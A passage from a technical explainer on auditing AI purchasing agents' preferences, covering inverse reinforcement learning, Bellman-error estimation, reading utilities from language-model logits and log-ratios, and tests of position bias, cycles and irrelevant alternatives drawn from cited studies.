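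In a study of people reading serialised fiction, who could always stop, Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) set the reward for stopping, and the value of having stopped, to 0. This determined the value of the other states and, with it, the reward for reading on. Checking out could serve the same purpose for a purchasing agent. The remaining difficulty is practical, since training two models against each other can be unstable.

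### Learning values with neural networks

When there are too many states to list, the analyst can train a neural network to estimate a state's value from its description. One approach is to fit the network's parameters and the reward weights together by maximising the likelihood minus a penalty for the *Bellman error*, the amount by which the estimated values violate the soft Bellman equation.

A small Bellman error does not guarantee accurate values. Rawat and Rust show that adding a constant C to every value creates a Bellman error of only (1 − γ)C. With γ = 0.99, values that are all 100 too high would leave a Bellman error of 1. The added constant doesn't affect the comparison between two actions that both continue the task, but it does affect the comparison between continuing and checking out if the analyst has fixed the value of a finished task at 0.

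Computing the Bellman error normally requires the transition probabilities. Kang explains that a single logged transition gives an unbiased estimate of this error, but squaring that estimate gives a biased estimate of the squared error. Suppose an action has a reward of 0 and leads, with equal probability, to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. With γ = 1, its Q is 5. Every logged transition differs from this by 5, so the average squared error is 25 even though Q is correct. A program that minimised this average would tend to push the values of the two next states towards each other.

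Kang and colleagues correct the bias with a second network that learns the average value of the next state. They use it to estimate how much of the squared error comes from chance, then subtract that part. The reward is then Q minus γ times the second network's estimate. The method still needs an anchor action, because the soft Bellman equation can be checked against the data only where the reward is known.

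They prove that the procedure finds the best solution and that the error in its parameters shrinks with the square root of the sample size, provided that the networks can represent the true functions. They tested the method on simulations of the bus-engine problem, including versions with many more states, and it matched or outperformed the alternatives. They did not test it on AI agents.

An analyst who does without a model of the environment also assumes that the agent's expectations match what usually happens. An agent that wrongly expects printers to sell out will buy one early, and the analyst may conclude that it values printers highly. The older methods can lead to the same error if the analyst estimates transition probabilities from the log and assumes that the agent knows them. Auditors who test an agent in a simulated shop at least know the true probabilities, so they need a model-free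 method less than economists studying people do.

### Histories that never repeat

All these methods need a state, and for a language-model agent the most complete state is the text in its context. This includes the request, the product pages, the results of tool calls and whatever the agent has written so far. Two runs of the same task soon produce different text, so almost no history occurs twice. If the analyst treated each history as a separate state, every logged action would have a frequency of 100 per cent. The two-step method would then estimate the continuation value as 0 wherever the agent took the anchor, and as infinite everywhere else.

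The analyst therefore has to choose a *state summary*, such as the items in the basket, the money left, the products seen and the number of searches made. If two histories have the same summary but the agent behaves differently after them, the summary leaves something out.

Including more text in the state can make the fitted weights less informative. Suppose the agent writes "I will take the cheapest one" before it buys. Adding this sentence to the state would make the purchase easy to predict, but the weight on price would then add almost nothing to the prediction. An auditor who wants to know how the agent trades price against quality should treat such a sentence as part of the choice.

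A neural network can also take text as input. Lee and colleagues used the text of whole chapters as the state in their study of readers. But if the reward can depend on the text in any way, an auditor can't read from it how much the agent would pay for an extra star. One remedy is to fit a simple logit model to the neural model's predictions and read the trade-offs from the logit model, as Rawat and Rust describe in a travel study by Liang and colleagues. The auditor then has to choose the logit model's features.

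### What happens to a missing feature

If a feature affects the agent's choices but is missing from the model, the weights of the other features absorb its effect. Suppose an agent gives each dollar of price a weight of −0.1 and fast delivery a weight of 2. In every logged choice, it picks between an item with slow delivery and an otherwise identical one with fast delivery that costs $15 more. The log-odds of picking the fast one are 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. An analyst who leaves out delivery must explain this with price alone, and estimates the weight of price as 0.5/15, or about +0.03, so the agent appears to prefer higher prices. The model still fits these choices perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error.

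In a sequential task, a missing variable can distort the weights even if it has no effect on the reward. Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan demonstrated this with simulated data on 400 buses over 100 periods. They added ten variables to Rust's problem, each with ten possible values, but only two mattered. These two divided the buses' situations into four groups. Depending on the scenario, the group affected the cost of a new engine, how fast mileage built up, both or neither.

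Their method, *recursive partitioning*, builds a state summary from the data. It starts with all the situations in one group and tries every way of splitting them on a single variable. It keeps the split that best improves the prediction of choices and next states, then repeats the process within the new groups. The analyst can use held-out data to decide when to stop and how much weight to give to predicting next states. The method doesn't estimate rewards at this stage, so computing time rises only in proportion to the number of variables. The groups can be used as an ordinary state variable in any of the estimation methods.

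The true weight on mileage was −0.2. The table shows the average estimates for the scenarios in which a bus had a 50 per cent chance of moving to the next group in each period.

| What the group affected | Variables ignored | Two groups allowed | Four groups allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine cost and mileage | −0.123 | −0.182 | −0.199 |
| Engine cost only | −0.170 | −0.096 | −0.201 |
| Mileage only | −0.174 | −0.236 | −0.200 |
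| Neither | −0.199 | −0.199 | −0.198 |

When the group affected only how fast mileage built up, ignoring it still made the weight 13 per cent too small. Too coarse a summary was sometimes worse than none, as in the two middle rows. Allowing six groups did no noticeable harm, so with plenty of data it seems safer to allow too many groups than too few.

The simulation suited the method because the true groups had sharp boundaries along single variables. A language-model agent may respond to the tone of a product description or to a combination of earlier messages. The analyst would first have to turn these into variables, because the method can discard irrelevant variables but cannot add missing ones.

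### Choosing a method

An auditor with a small state summary and a known environment has little reason to use neural networks. For the basket model with 231 states, computing the exact likelihood takes a fraction of a second, and the auditor's effort is better spent on the features. More elaborate methods help when the auditor can't list the states or doesn't know how one leads to the next.

| Method | What the analyst needs | Main cost or risk | Best suited to |
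|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point | A list of states and their transition probabilities | Solving the whole task for every trial set of weights | Small state summaries and short logs |
| Two-step method | The same, plus reliable choice frequencies and, usually, an anchor action | Errors from rare choices carry over into the weights | Many reruns of the same requests |
| Nested pseudo-likelihood | The same as nested fixed point, plus a rough first estimate of the policy | The rounds may not settle down | Medium-sized tasks with noisy frequencies |
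| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | A known environment and the feature totals from the log | A backward and a forward pass for every update | Routes, baskets and other tasks with predictable outcomes |
| Adversarial methods | A simulator in which to run a stand-in policy | Unstable training, and rewards mixed up with values unless an anchor separates them | Large or text-based states |
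| Kang and colleagues' model-free method | A large log that includes next states, and an anchor action | Values are unreliable where the log is thin | Large tasks in an unknown environment |

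## Reading preferences from a language model's own probabilities

The two-step method depends on how often the agent takes each action, so rare actions make it imprecise. A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text before it writes anything. An auditor who can see these probabilities doesn't have to estimate them from counts. Auditors can see them in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) had to rely on repeated sampling for closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

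### Logits and decoding temperature

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it computes a score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If u(i) is the logit of token i and T is the decoding temperature,

P(i) = exp(u(i)/T) / Σ exp(u(j)/T), summing over the whole vocabulary.

This is the logit model again, with T as the scale of the noise. Buchanan and Foster therefore use the logits directly as utilities when a model chooses from a menu by answering with a single letter.

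Suppose the logits are 3 for "A" (paper) and 2 for "B" (toner). Of the probability these two share, paper gets 73 per cent at temperature T = 1, 88 per cent at T = 0.5 and 62 per cent at T = 2. The log-odds are 1, 2 and 0.5, and multiplying each by T gives the difference between the logits, which is 1. An auditor who doesn't know the temperature could mistake a low setting for a strong preference. At T = 0 the model always writes the token with the highest logit, so an auditor can tell from its choices only which option it ranks first, and needs the logits to measure the gap between options.

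Some of the probability always goes to tokens outside the menu, because the model might begin its answer with "I" instead of A or B. This doesn't affect the odds between A and B. But if the two letters together have a probability of only 2 per cent, their odds describe an answer the model hardly ever gives.

### Why logits correspond to values

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. They show that the logits of any language model are the optimal Q-values for some reward function. A logit therefore corresponds to a Q-value, not to the immediate reward.

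In the tree, logits of 1 for A and 1.862 for B would reproduce the agent's choices. To find B's immediate reward, the analyst still has to subtract the log-sum of the next step's logits from B's logit.

However, adding a constant to all the logits at one step doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Logits of 6, 6 and 5 for the final options would produce the same behaviour as 1, 1 and 0, but the log-sum would be 6.862 instead of 1.862, and B's immediate reward would be calculated as −5 instead of 0. Rafailov and colleagues also warn that the implied reward function may not be smooth or well behaved. Their result holds for every language model, presumably including one with random weights, so it isn't evidence that a model is pursuing anything.

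### From tokens to actions

A purchasing agent acts by writing a tool call, such as one that adds an item to the basket. The probability of the call is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it, as *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) sets out. If a call has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is 0.36. Analysts usually add the logarithms instead, because the product soon becomes tiny. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) notes that treating several tokens as one step changes neither the probability of the text nor the value derived from it.

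This makes very large option sets easier to handle. Suppose a catalogue identifies its items by six-digit codes and each digit is one token. The model then chooses six tokens in turn, and the product of their probabilities is the probability of one item out of a million. The analyst doesn't need to sum over the million items, because the probabilities from each softmax already add up to 1.

Different strings can mean the same action. An agent might identify paper by name or by product code, or list the quantity before the item. Suppose two strings that buy paper have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.18, and the only string that buys toner has a probability of 0.30. The most likely string buys toner, but the agent buys paper more often, 38 per cent of the time compared with 30 per cent for toner. The log-odds of paper over toner are 0.24, whereas comparing only the most likely string for each would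 give −0.41. An auditor should therefore add up the probabilities of all equivalent strings, or restrict the agent to a format with only one string per action. If the probabilities of all the listed strings add up to 0.97, the auditor can have missed at most 3 per cent of the agent's behaviour.

Longer strings tend to have lower probabilities, since each extra token multiplies the string's probability by a number below 1. A ten-token product name whose tokens each have a probability of 0.95 has a probability of only 0.60. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that for long free-form answers, the probability of matching a reference answer exactly is tiny, and considers averaging the log-probability per token instead. This average is a poor measure of preference. Two tokens at 0.5 and ten tokens at 0.87 both multiply to about 0.25, so the agent writes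 both strings about equally often, but the longer one gets a much higher average. It is safer to use each string's full probability and add up the probabilities of equivalent strings.

Temperature has a less obvious effect on actions that take several tokens. Suppose the agent first writes "lamp" with probability 0.4 or "printer" with probability 0.6, and after "printer" it picks one of two printers with equal probability. At T = 1, the lamp is the most likely choice at 40 per cent, and each printer has 30 per cent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 favours the more likely token at each step, so "printer" rises to 69 per cent. Each printer then has 35 per cent and the lamp has 31 per cent. If the temperature applied to whole actions, the lamp would have risen to 47 per cent. An auditor therefore can't correct for temperature by rescaling the log-odds between finished actions, and has to use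 the logits of each token instead.

### When the model reasons first

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. The probability of the action then depends on the particular reasoning in that run, so the auditor also needs to know how often the agent reasons its way to each choice. The policy is an average over all the reasoning z that the agent might write:

π(a|s) = Σ P(z|s) P(a|s,z).

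Nobody can list every possible chain of reasoning, so the auditor runs the same request many times, computes the probability of the action after each chain, and averages the results.

The auditor has to average the probabilities, not their logarithms. Suppose half the chains give paper a probability of 0.98 and the other half 0.02. The agent buys paper half the time, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives only 14 per cent. Averaging the logarithms never gives a higher figure than averaging the probabilities. *RLP* (2025), which trains models to reason before predicting the next token, uses this to derive a lower bound on the log-probability of that token.

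When the reasoning almost determines the choice, averaging the model's probabilities takes nearly as many runs as counting purchases. In this example, averaging probabilities over 100 runs gives a standard error of 4.8 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for counting. If each chain of reasoning instead left the probability at either 0.4 or 0.6, the standard error would be 1 point, and counting would need 25 times as many runs to match it.

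### Comparing the model with its earlier version

The probabilities also help to show what a model's training rewarded. Developers often train a model to earn rewards while penalising it for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the version from which this stage of training started. The model then maximises the expected total of

r(s,a) − η log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)],

where π_ref is the reference model's policy and η sets the weight of the penalty.

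Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, derive a simple formula for the best policy under this objective. Let γ = 1, and let Q(s,a) be the reward of an action plus the expected value of the next state, after subtracting later penalties. The derivation has three steps:

1. In each state, the best policy maximises Σ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − η log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))].
2. As in Kang's derivation with an entropy bonus, the expression in square brackets must be the same for every action at the maximum.
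3. The average of that expression is the value of the state, V(s). Since it is the same for every action, each one must equal V(s).

Rearranging gives

η log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = Q(s,a) − V(s),

which is the advantage. The policy has the same form as in Matějka and McKay's model of costly attention, with the reference model in place of P⁰.

For example, suppose the reference model buys the printer 20 per cent of the time and the lamp 80 per cent, and the trained model buys them 60 and 40 per cent. With η = 1, the advantages are ln 3 = 1.10 for the printer and ln 0.5 = −0.69 for the lamp, so the printer's Q under this training reward is 1.79 higher than the lamp's. The trained model's log-odds of buying the printer over the lamp are only 0.41, because it started from a model that strongly favoured the lamp. If the auditor doesn't know η, the log-ratios give only the relative sizes of the advantages.

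### What the log-ratios add up to

When each action has only one possible outcome, Q(s,a) is r(s,a) + V(s'), so each log-ratio equals r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s) after multiplying by η. The intermediate values cancel along a trajectory, as they did in recursive logit, and the value at the end is zero:

η Σ log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = total reward − V(s₀).

The starting value V(s₀) is the same for every run of the same request, so the difference between two runs' sums is the difference between their total rewards. This doesn't hold for runs of different requests, because their starting values differ. Similarly, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that the log-ratio determines the reward of a single response only up to a constant for each prompt.

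*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, relies on this cancellation. Rafailov and colleagues applied the formula token by token to a small DPO-trained model that summarised Reddit posts. They inserted a wrong salary and a wrong job level into a summary, and the wrong words stood out in the log-ratios. They showed only a few examples and did not measure a success rate.

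They also had the model search for summaries with a high overall probability, which in theory amounts to searching for high reward. Keeping the five best partial summaries at each step improved the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15 per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate. The implied reward therefore seems less reliable for text unlike what the model normally writes.

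Agents usually face uncertain outcomes, since a supplier may be out of stock or a user may change their mind. Q then contains the expected value of the next state, while the run continues from the state that actually occurred. Let u be the difference, V(s') − E V(s'), which measures how lucky the outcome was. The sum becomes

η Σ log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = total reward − V(s₀) − Σ u.

Suppose an agent has only one supplier to try, and the order is worth 10 if the toner is in stock and 0 if it isn't, with equal probability, so the starting value is 5. The log-ratio is 0 either way because the agent had no choice. The formula also gives 0 either way: 10 − 5 − 5 if the toner is in stock, and 0 − 5 + 5 if it isn't.

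An auditor can't calculate the luck terms from the two models' probabilities alone, and so can no longer work out the total reward of a single run from the log-ratios. The luck terms average out to zero over many runs, however, and the formula for each action's advantage remains exact because Q already includes the expected outcome. Oh and colleagues therefore use the log-ratio to measure advantage, and call this measure *progress advantage*.

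All of this assumes that training found the best policy. For tasks with a single reward at the end, *VIMPO* (2026) makes the relationship a training target by pushing each run's summed log-ratio towards its reward minus its group's average. Many other algorithms have no explicit penalty and only limit how far the probabilities can move. Oh and colleagues prove that such limits keep the trained model close to its reference, but closeness alone doesn't make the log-ratio equal the advantage, so the formula has weaker support for these models.

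### Testing the log-ratio on agents

Oh and colleagues tested the log-ratio on published pairs of models without training them further. In one experiment, each agent attempted a task eight times, and they used the log-ratio to pick one of the runs. The table shows success rates in per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters. *Greedy decoding* means a single run at a temperature of zero.

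| Task | Average of the eight runs | Run picked by log-ratio | Greedy decoding | At least one of eight succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 26.4 | 42.0 | 21.0 | 49.0 |
| Airline customer service (τ²-bench) | 64.8 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 78.0 |
| Multi-turn tool calls (BFCL) | 38.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 48.0 |
| Office, banking and travel tasks (AgentDojo) | 89.0 | 91.8 | 94.8 | 94.8 |

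The gain was largest in the simulated shop, where a 14-billion-parameter model trained to check reasoning steps reached only 33 per cent. On AgentDojo, greedy decoding did better than picking among eight runs. The pattern was similar for Gemma4-4B, a smaller model, whose average success across the four benchmarks rose from 33.1 to 38.8 per cent.

The log-ratio also helped to predict which runs would succeed. Predictors were compared by the chance that they scored a successful run higher than a failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over four models, the log-ratio achieved 0.78 on airline tasks and 0.67 on retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged each run after reading all of it, achieved 0.64 on airline tasks and 0.82 on retail tasks. The airline set has only 50 tasks, and for one model the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.44 to 0.96. Oh and colleagues don't claim a statistically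 significant improvement in general.

These results are somewhat optimistic, because Oh and colleagues tried 25 ways of combining the token scores and reported the best one for each setting. With one fixed combination per application, the log-ratio still ranked first of eight methods at picking runs and second at predicting success. The theory uses a plain sum, but the best combinations often used the mean, minimum or maximum. The benchmarks therefore show that the log-ratio contains useful information about success, but they do not test whether it equals the advantage.

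A log-ratio can also reflect the task as much as the agent. For example, scores from the Gemma pair predicted the success of airline runs by two Qwen models, at 0.75 and 0.73. An auditor who scored one company's agent with another company's models would learn how well the agent's actions fit the second company's training, but would learn nothing directly about the agent's preferences.

The choice of reference model matters too. In a controlled test, Oh and colleagues trained a small model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and used the log-ratio to pick one of 128 runs for each of 64 puzzles. They picked a successful run every time with the true reference model, but did only 4.1 percentage points better than chance with an earlier version. Developers rarely publish the true reference, so most of the pairs in the main experiments used the base model, from before any instruction training, as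 the reference.

### Log-ratios as rewards during training

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar log-ratio to train agents. Its method, iStar, trains a second language model on pairs of better and worse trajectories. Each step in a trajectory consists of reasoning and the action that follows it. The reward for a step is η times the log-ratio of the probabilities that the second model and the agent's previous version assign to that step. The agent learns from these step rewards and the final result.

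On WebShop, iStar succeeded in 86.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 77.4 per cent for the same algorithm using only the final result. On a visual version of Sokoban, the figures were 91.7 and 86.3 per cent. On hard scenarios in SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations, scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16 on a ten-point scale. These are gains of about 2 and 7 per cent, although Liu and colleagues report them as 14 and 48 per cent.

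Rewarding whole steps worked better than rewarding single tokens, with 89.1 against 82.0 per cent success on WebShop. In Sokoban, the learned rewards also beat the game's own step rewards, by 93.0 to 87.5 per cent, possibly because the game's rewards cover only the current move, while an advantage includes what the move leads to. Both comparisons used one training run per method.

For an auditor, iStar's log-ratio measures something different from Oh and colleagues'. It comes from the second model, so it reflects which trajectories the training process counted as better, and the agent may not have learned to favour the same steps. The reference also changes throughout training, so rewards from early and late rounds don't share a baseline.

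### What the log-ratio leaves out

The log-ratio describes only what changed between the two models. If the reference model and the trained model both buy the house brand 90 per cent of the time, the log-ratio is 0, although the agent strongly favours the house brand. In the lamp-and-printer example, the trained model's log-odds of 0.41 in favour of the printer are the sum of −1.39 from the reference model and 1.79 from training. An auditor needs the 0.41 to predict purchases and the 1.79 to learn what the training rewarded. The −1.39 may come from earlier training or from patterns in the text the model learned from, and the auditor can't separate these sources by comparing only these two models.

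A large log-ratio also doesn't mean that each action became better. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) added up the log-ratios over whole runs of command-line tasks, including the reasoning. For successful runs, the total was about 228 when the trained model produced them and 26 when the base model did. Much of this gap is expected, because a model's own text is on average more probable under that model than under another. The 26 is more informative, because for the same reason the average over all the base model's runs, successful or not, would be negative.

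Zhu and colleagues then compared the two models' next steps from identical situations in other tasks. The trained model's steps were better in only 46.8 per cent of situations in a coding task and 42.8 per cent in a grid game called FrozenLake. After a deliberately inserted mistake, the figures rose to 67.3 and 65.7 per cent. If training had found the best policy, the trained model's average Q would be at least as high as the reference's in every state. These results don't test that exactly, because Zhu and colleagues scored the code by the tests it passed and the game moves by assuming perfect play afterwards, whereas Q depends on how the trained model would continue. Still, an auditor should check log-ratios against the agent's actual choices before treating them as advantages.

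## Testing whether the choices fit a stable preference

Every method described so far returns a set of weights, even for an agent that has no stable preference. Suppose an agent picks paper over toner, toner over staples, and staples over paper, each 60 per cent of the time. A logit model fitted to equal numbers of choices from each pair gives all three items the same value and predicts 50 per cent for every pair. The auditor would report that the agent is indifferent between the items, even though it favours one item in each pair, in a cycle that no ranking can describe.

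An auditor can detect this by giving the agent small menus for which any stable preference implies a definite pattern of choices. Buchanan and Foster ran six such tests on 12 language models.

### Portfolios and the mirrored order

Each of Buchanan and Foster's menus offered two investment portfolios and listed only the expected annual return (2 to 18 per cent) and the standard deviation (10 to 55 per cent), which measures how widely the return varies. The model had to answer with one letter, without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster read the logits of the seven open-weight models and mostly used repeated answers for the five closed ones. The results therefore describe one-token choices from two or three options. Stronger models than all twelve have since been released.

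Models often favour a letter or a position whatever it stands for, so the researchers also ran the menus with the portfolios swapped. Swapping reverses the difference in value but leaves the advantage of being option A unchanged, so

value difference = ½ (log-odds of A in the original order − log-odds of A in the swapped order).

Suppose the log-odds of answering A are 1.5 when A is the safer portfolio and −0.5 when A is the riskier one. The safer portfolio's utility is then 1.0 higher than the riskier one's, and being option A adds 0.5. With 20 search results there are about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, so an auditor of a shopping agent cannot test them all and has to shuffle the results at random and include position as an attribute.

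To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted a logit model in which a portfolio with expected return m and standard deviation s has the value

V = m − β(m² + s²).

A positive β means that the model accepts a lower return to avoid risk. All twelve models had a positive β, but its size varied by a factor of almost four. A model with a β below 0.0046 prefers a portfolio with a return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 30 to one with a return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 10. Qwen 3 (8B), at 0.0031, would usually choose the riskier portfolio, and Ministral 3, at 0.0114, would usually choose the safer one.

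The table shows β, three of the test scores (1 is perfect), and the noise scale σ, which is the inverse of the scale that Buchanan and Foster report.

| Model | Identical options | No cycles | Added option | Risk aversion β | Noise σ (points of return) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 | 0.7 |
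| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 | 10.2 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 | 6.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 | 2.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 | 2.0 |
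| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 | 1.0 |

The models mostly passed two further tests. Most assigned nearly all their probability to the letters on the menu, although Llama 3.1 (70B) assigned about a quarter to other tokens. When the researchers gradually changed a portfolio from worse than a reference portfolio to better, every model's preference switched at some point.

### Identical options

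If both letters stand for the same portfolio, a model should give them the same probability. The score is 1 minus the gap between the two probabilities divided by their sum, so a split of 80 to 20 scores 0.4. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, which corresponds to a split more lopsided than 95 to 5.

Buchanan and Foster argue in their main text that this has no economic consequence, because the model ends up with the same portfolio either way. But their appendix shows that position sometimes determines which portfolio a model chooses. The seven open-weight models never gave the same letter in both orders when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. They did so in 14 per cent of menus with a trade-off between return and risk, and in 42 per cent of menus where the two portfolios had equal estimated value.

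The score is also a poor guide to which models have the problem. Position decided only 4.4 per cent of trade-offs for Gemma 4, which scored 0.000, but 14.4 per cent for Llama 3.1 (8B), which had the best score. This happens because the score rises as answers become more random, and a model that chose at random would score 1. Llama's answers were so noisy that an advantage worth 10 percentage points of return would raise the probability of choosing an option from 50 to only 60 per cent.

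A large catalogue may list dozens of similar brands of paper, so an agent will often find several options almost equally good, and their position on the page can decide many of its purchases. An analyst who uses McFadden's sampling method should record where each sampled option stood on the original page, since its place in the sample doesn't show where the agent saw it. If the shop always sorts by price, this record won't separate the effect of position from the effect of price, because the two always change together.

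### Dominated options

One portfolio dominates another if it has a higher return and a lower standard deviation. All twelve models gave the dominating portfolio the higher probability in every menu. The test is lenient, because a probability of 51 per cent would be enough to pass, but the open-weight models passed easily, with log-odds averaging 6.1, or odds of about 450 to 1.

If an agent failed this test, attribute weights would be a less reliable way to handle large option sets. For example, if it regularly bought the more expensive of two otherwise identical items, the weight on price would have the wrong sign, and the model would make wrong predictions about purchases across the catalogue.

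However, an agent that fails the test may still be consistent. It may treat a high price as a sign of quality, or respond to something the analyst didn't record. Buchanan and Foster note that a rational investor who enjoys risk might choose a dominated portfolio. The test therefore depends partly on what the analyst assumes any sensible agent would want.

### Cycles

If an agent prefers paper to toner and toner to staples, it should prefer paper to staples. If it instead prefers staples to paper, its preferences form a cycle that a trader could exploit. The agent would pay a little to swap staples for toner, a little more to swap toner for paper, and more still to swap paper for staples. It would then have the staples it started with and less money.

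Buchanan and Foster looked at sets of three portfolios and treated the option with the higher probability in each pair as preferred. They scored a set only if the first two comparisons formed a chain, so an agent with random preferences would score about 0.5. The models scored between 0.857 and 1.000. The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score, but its table gives 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

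Some of Haiku's cycles may come from sampling error. Each comparison used 50 answers, 25 in each order. If a model had a 55 per cent chance of choosing one option, 50 answers would still show a majority for the other about one time in five. But GPT-4o had no cycles under the same procedure, so sampling error may not be the whole explanation.

Cycles would be the most damaging failure because a value function gives each state a single number, and no set of numbers can reproduce a cycle. If the choices contain cycles, the estimates depend on which comparisons are in the log. In the opening example, an analyst who saw only paper against toner and toner against staples would predict that the agent picks paper over staples 69 per cent of the time, when it actually does so 40 per cent of the time.

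In a sequential task, an auditor has to compare choices made in the same state. If an agent prefers paper to toner at the start, and toner to paper once a printer is in the basket, those preferences do not form a cycle, because the basket has changed.

### Adding an option that should not matter

For this test, the researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two on both counts. Under the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other should stay the same. The softmax formula alone can't ensure this, because the menu text changed and the model computed new logits for all the options.

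The score is 2/(1 + exp(|D|)), where D is the change in the log-odds between the original two portfolios. A score of 0.5 means the odds tripled or fell to a third, and both Claude models scored close to this. The scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920, and no model came close to the near-perfect results of the tests for dominated options and cycles.

Buchanan and Foster point out that models with low scores on identical options also tend to score low here, and suggest that sensitivity to position causes both. Noisier answers raise both scores, which probably explains part of the pattern. The three noisiest models have three of the four highest scores for the added option. In terms of returns, the extra portfolio shifted the comparison by roughly 1.8 percentage points for Gemma 4, which had the lowest score, and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 (8B), which had the highest. Sampling error also lowers the scores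 of closed models somewhat, because it makes the odds appear to change even when they don't.

A shift in the odds from 2:1 to 6:1 does not reverse the ranking. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ordering of the options is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not. Unstable strength is a less serious problem than a cycle for an auditor who only wants to know which of two products the agent favours.

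Violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives are a serious problem for large option sets, because McFadden's sampling method and recursive logit both rely on that assumption. Weights estimated from pairs may also fail to predict choices from a page of 20 results. Buchanan and Foster's longest menu had only three options.

An auditor can test whether an agent's choices fit a stable preference by rerunning a purchase with some of the options the agent rarely chooses removed from the final step only, so that earlier choices stay the same.

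### Rewording the question

Buchanan and Foster repeated the tests on the seven open-weight models with two other wordings, one of them a compact list of the figures. Some models' risk aversion hardly changed. β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 for Gemma 4 and between 0.0031 and 0.0036 for Qwen 3 (8B). But Ministral 3's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 under both new wordings, which would reverse its preference in the earlier example. For Llama 3.1 (8B), β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015 with the compact list, which took it from the second most risk-averse of the seven models to the least.

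Asking for reasoning increased the estimated position bias in all four models tested, and in one the bias also changed direction. More decisive answers do not fully explain the increase. For Llama 3.1 (8B), being option A was worth about as much as an extra 4.5 percentage points of return without reasoning and 14.4 with it.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, ran similar checks on a task closer to shopping. Three models each chose one room from each of 240 different pairs of hotel rooms, priced from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. The researchers calculated how much each model would pay for features such as a harbour view. They excluded four smaller models, which tended to pick the first room or appeared to prefer higher prices, so the results cover only models that had passed a basic test.

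Even these models favoured a position. Dividing the first room's estimated advantage by the weight on price gives that advantage a value of about HK$960 for Llama 3.3 70B and HK$100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers swapped the rooms, the figures were about HK$660 and HK$150. After the swap, Llama's willingness to pay for the view fell from HK$511 to HK$193, GPT-4o's rose from HK$116 to HK$365, and Gemini's barely changed. Reusens and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Allouah and colleagues in which models favoured earlier options.

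Longer descriptions raised the value of a feature. Adding a sentence about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets roughly doubled what Gemini would pay for the view, and more than quadrupled it for the other two models. For all three, access to the hotel's club was worth roughly half as much without an explanation of what it included. Reusens and colleagues warn that sellers could exploit this. However, the explanation mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails, which are worth something, so some of the change may be a sensible response to information.

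Describing the user had the largest effects. When Gemini was told that the user was a student travelling as cheaply as possible, it chose the cheaper room every time, and the logit model could not be estimated because price alone predicted every choice. When Gemini was told that the user's company would pay for everything, its choices implied that club access was worth HK$92,562 a night, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. The figure is so high because price had almost stopped affecting its choices.

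### Choices that follow one another

An agent can pass all these tests on single choices and still be inconsistent over a whole task. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, compared single choices with whole tasks. In simple games about dividing money, most models favoured equal splits, and their estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than experiments usually find in people. Hiding the social context in the prompt moved them towards maximising their own payoff.

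The sequential task was a job search based on a model by the economist John McCall. In the standard version, a worker receives one wage offer per period and either takes the job for good or waits for another offer. More patient workers wait for higher wages, so the lowest wage a worker accepts reveals their discount factor.

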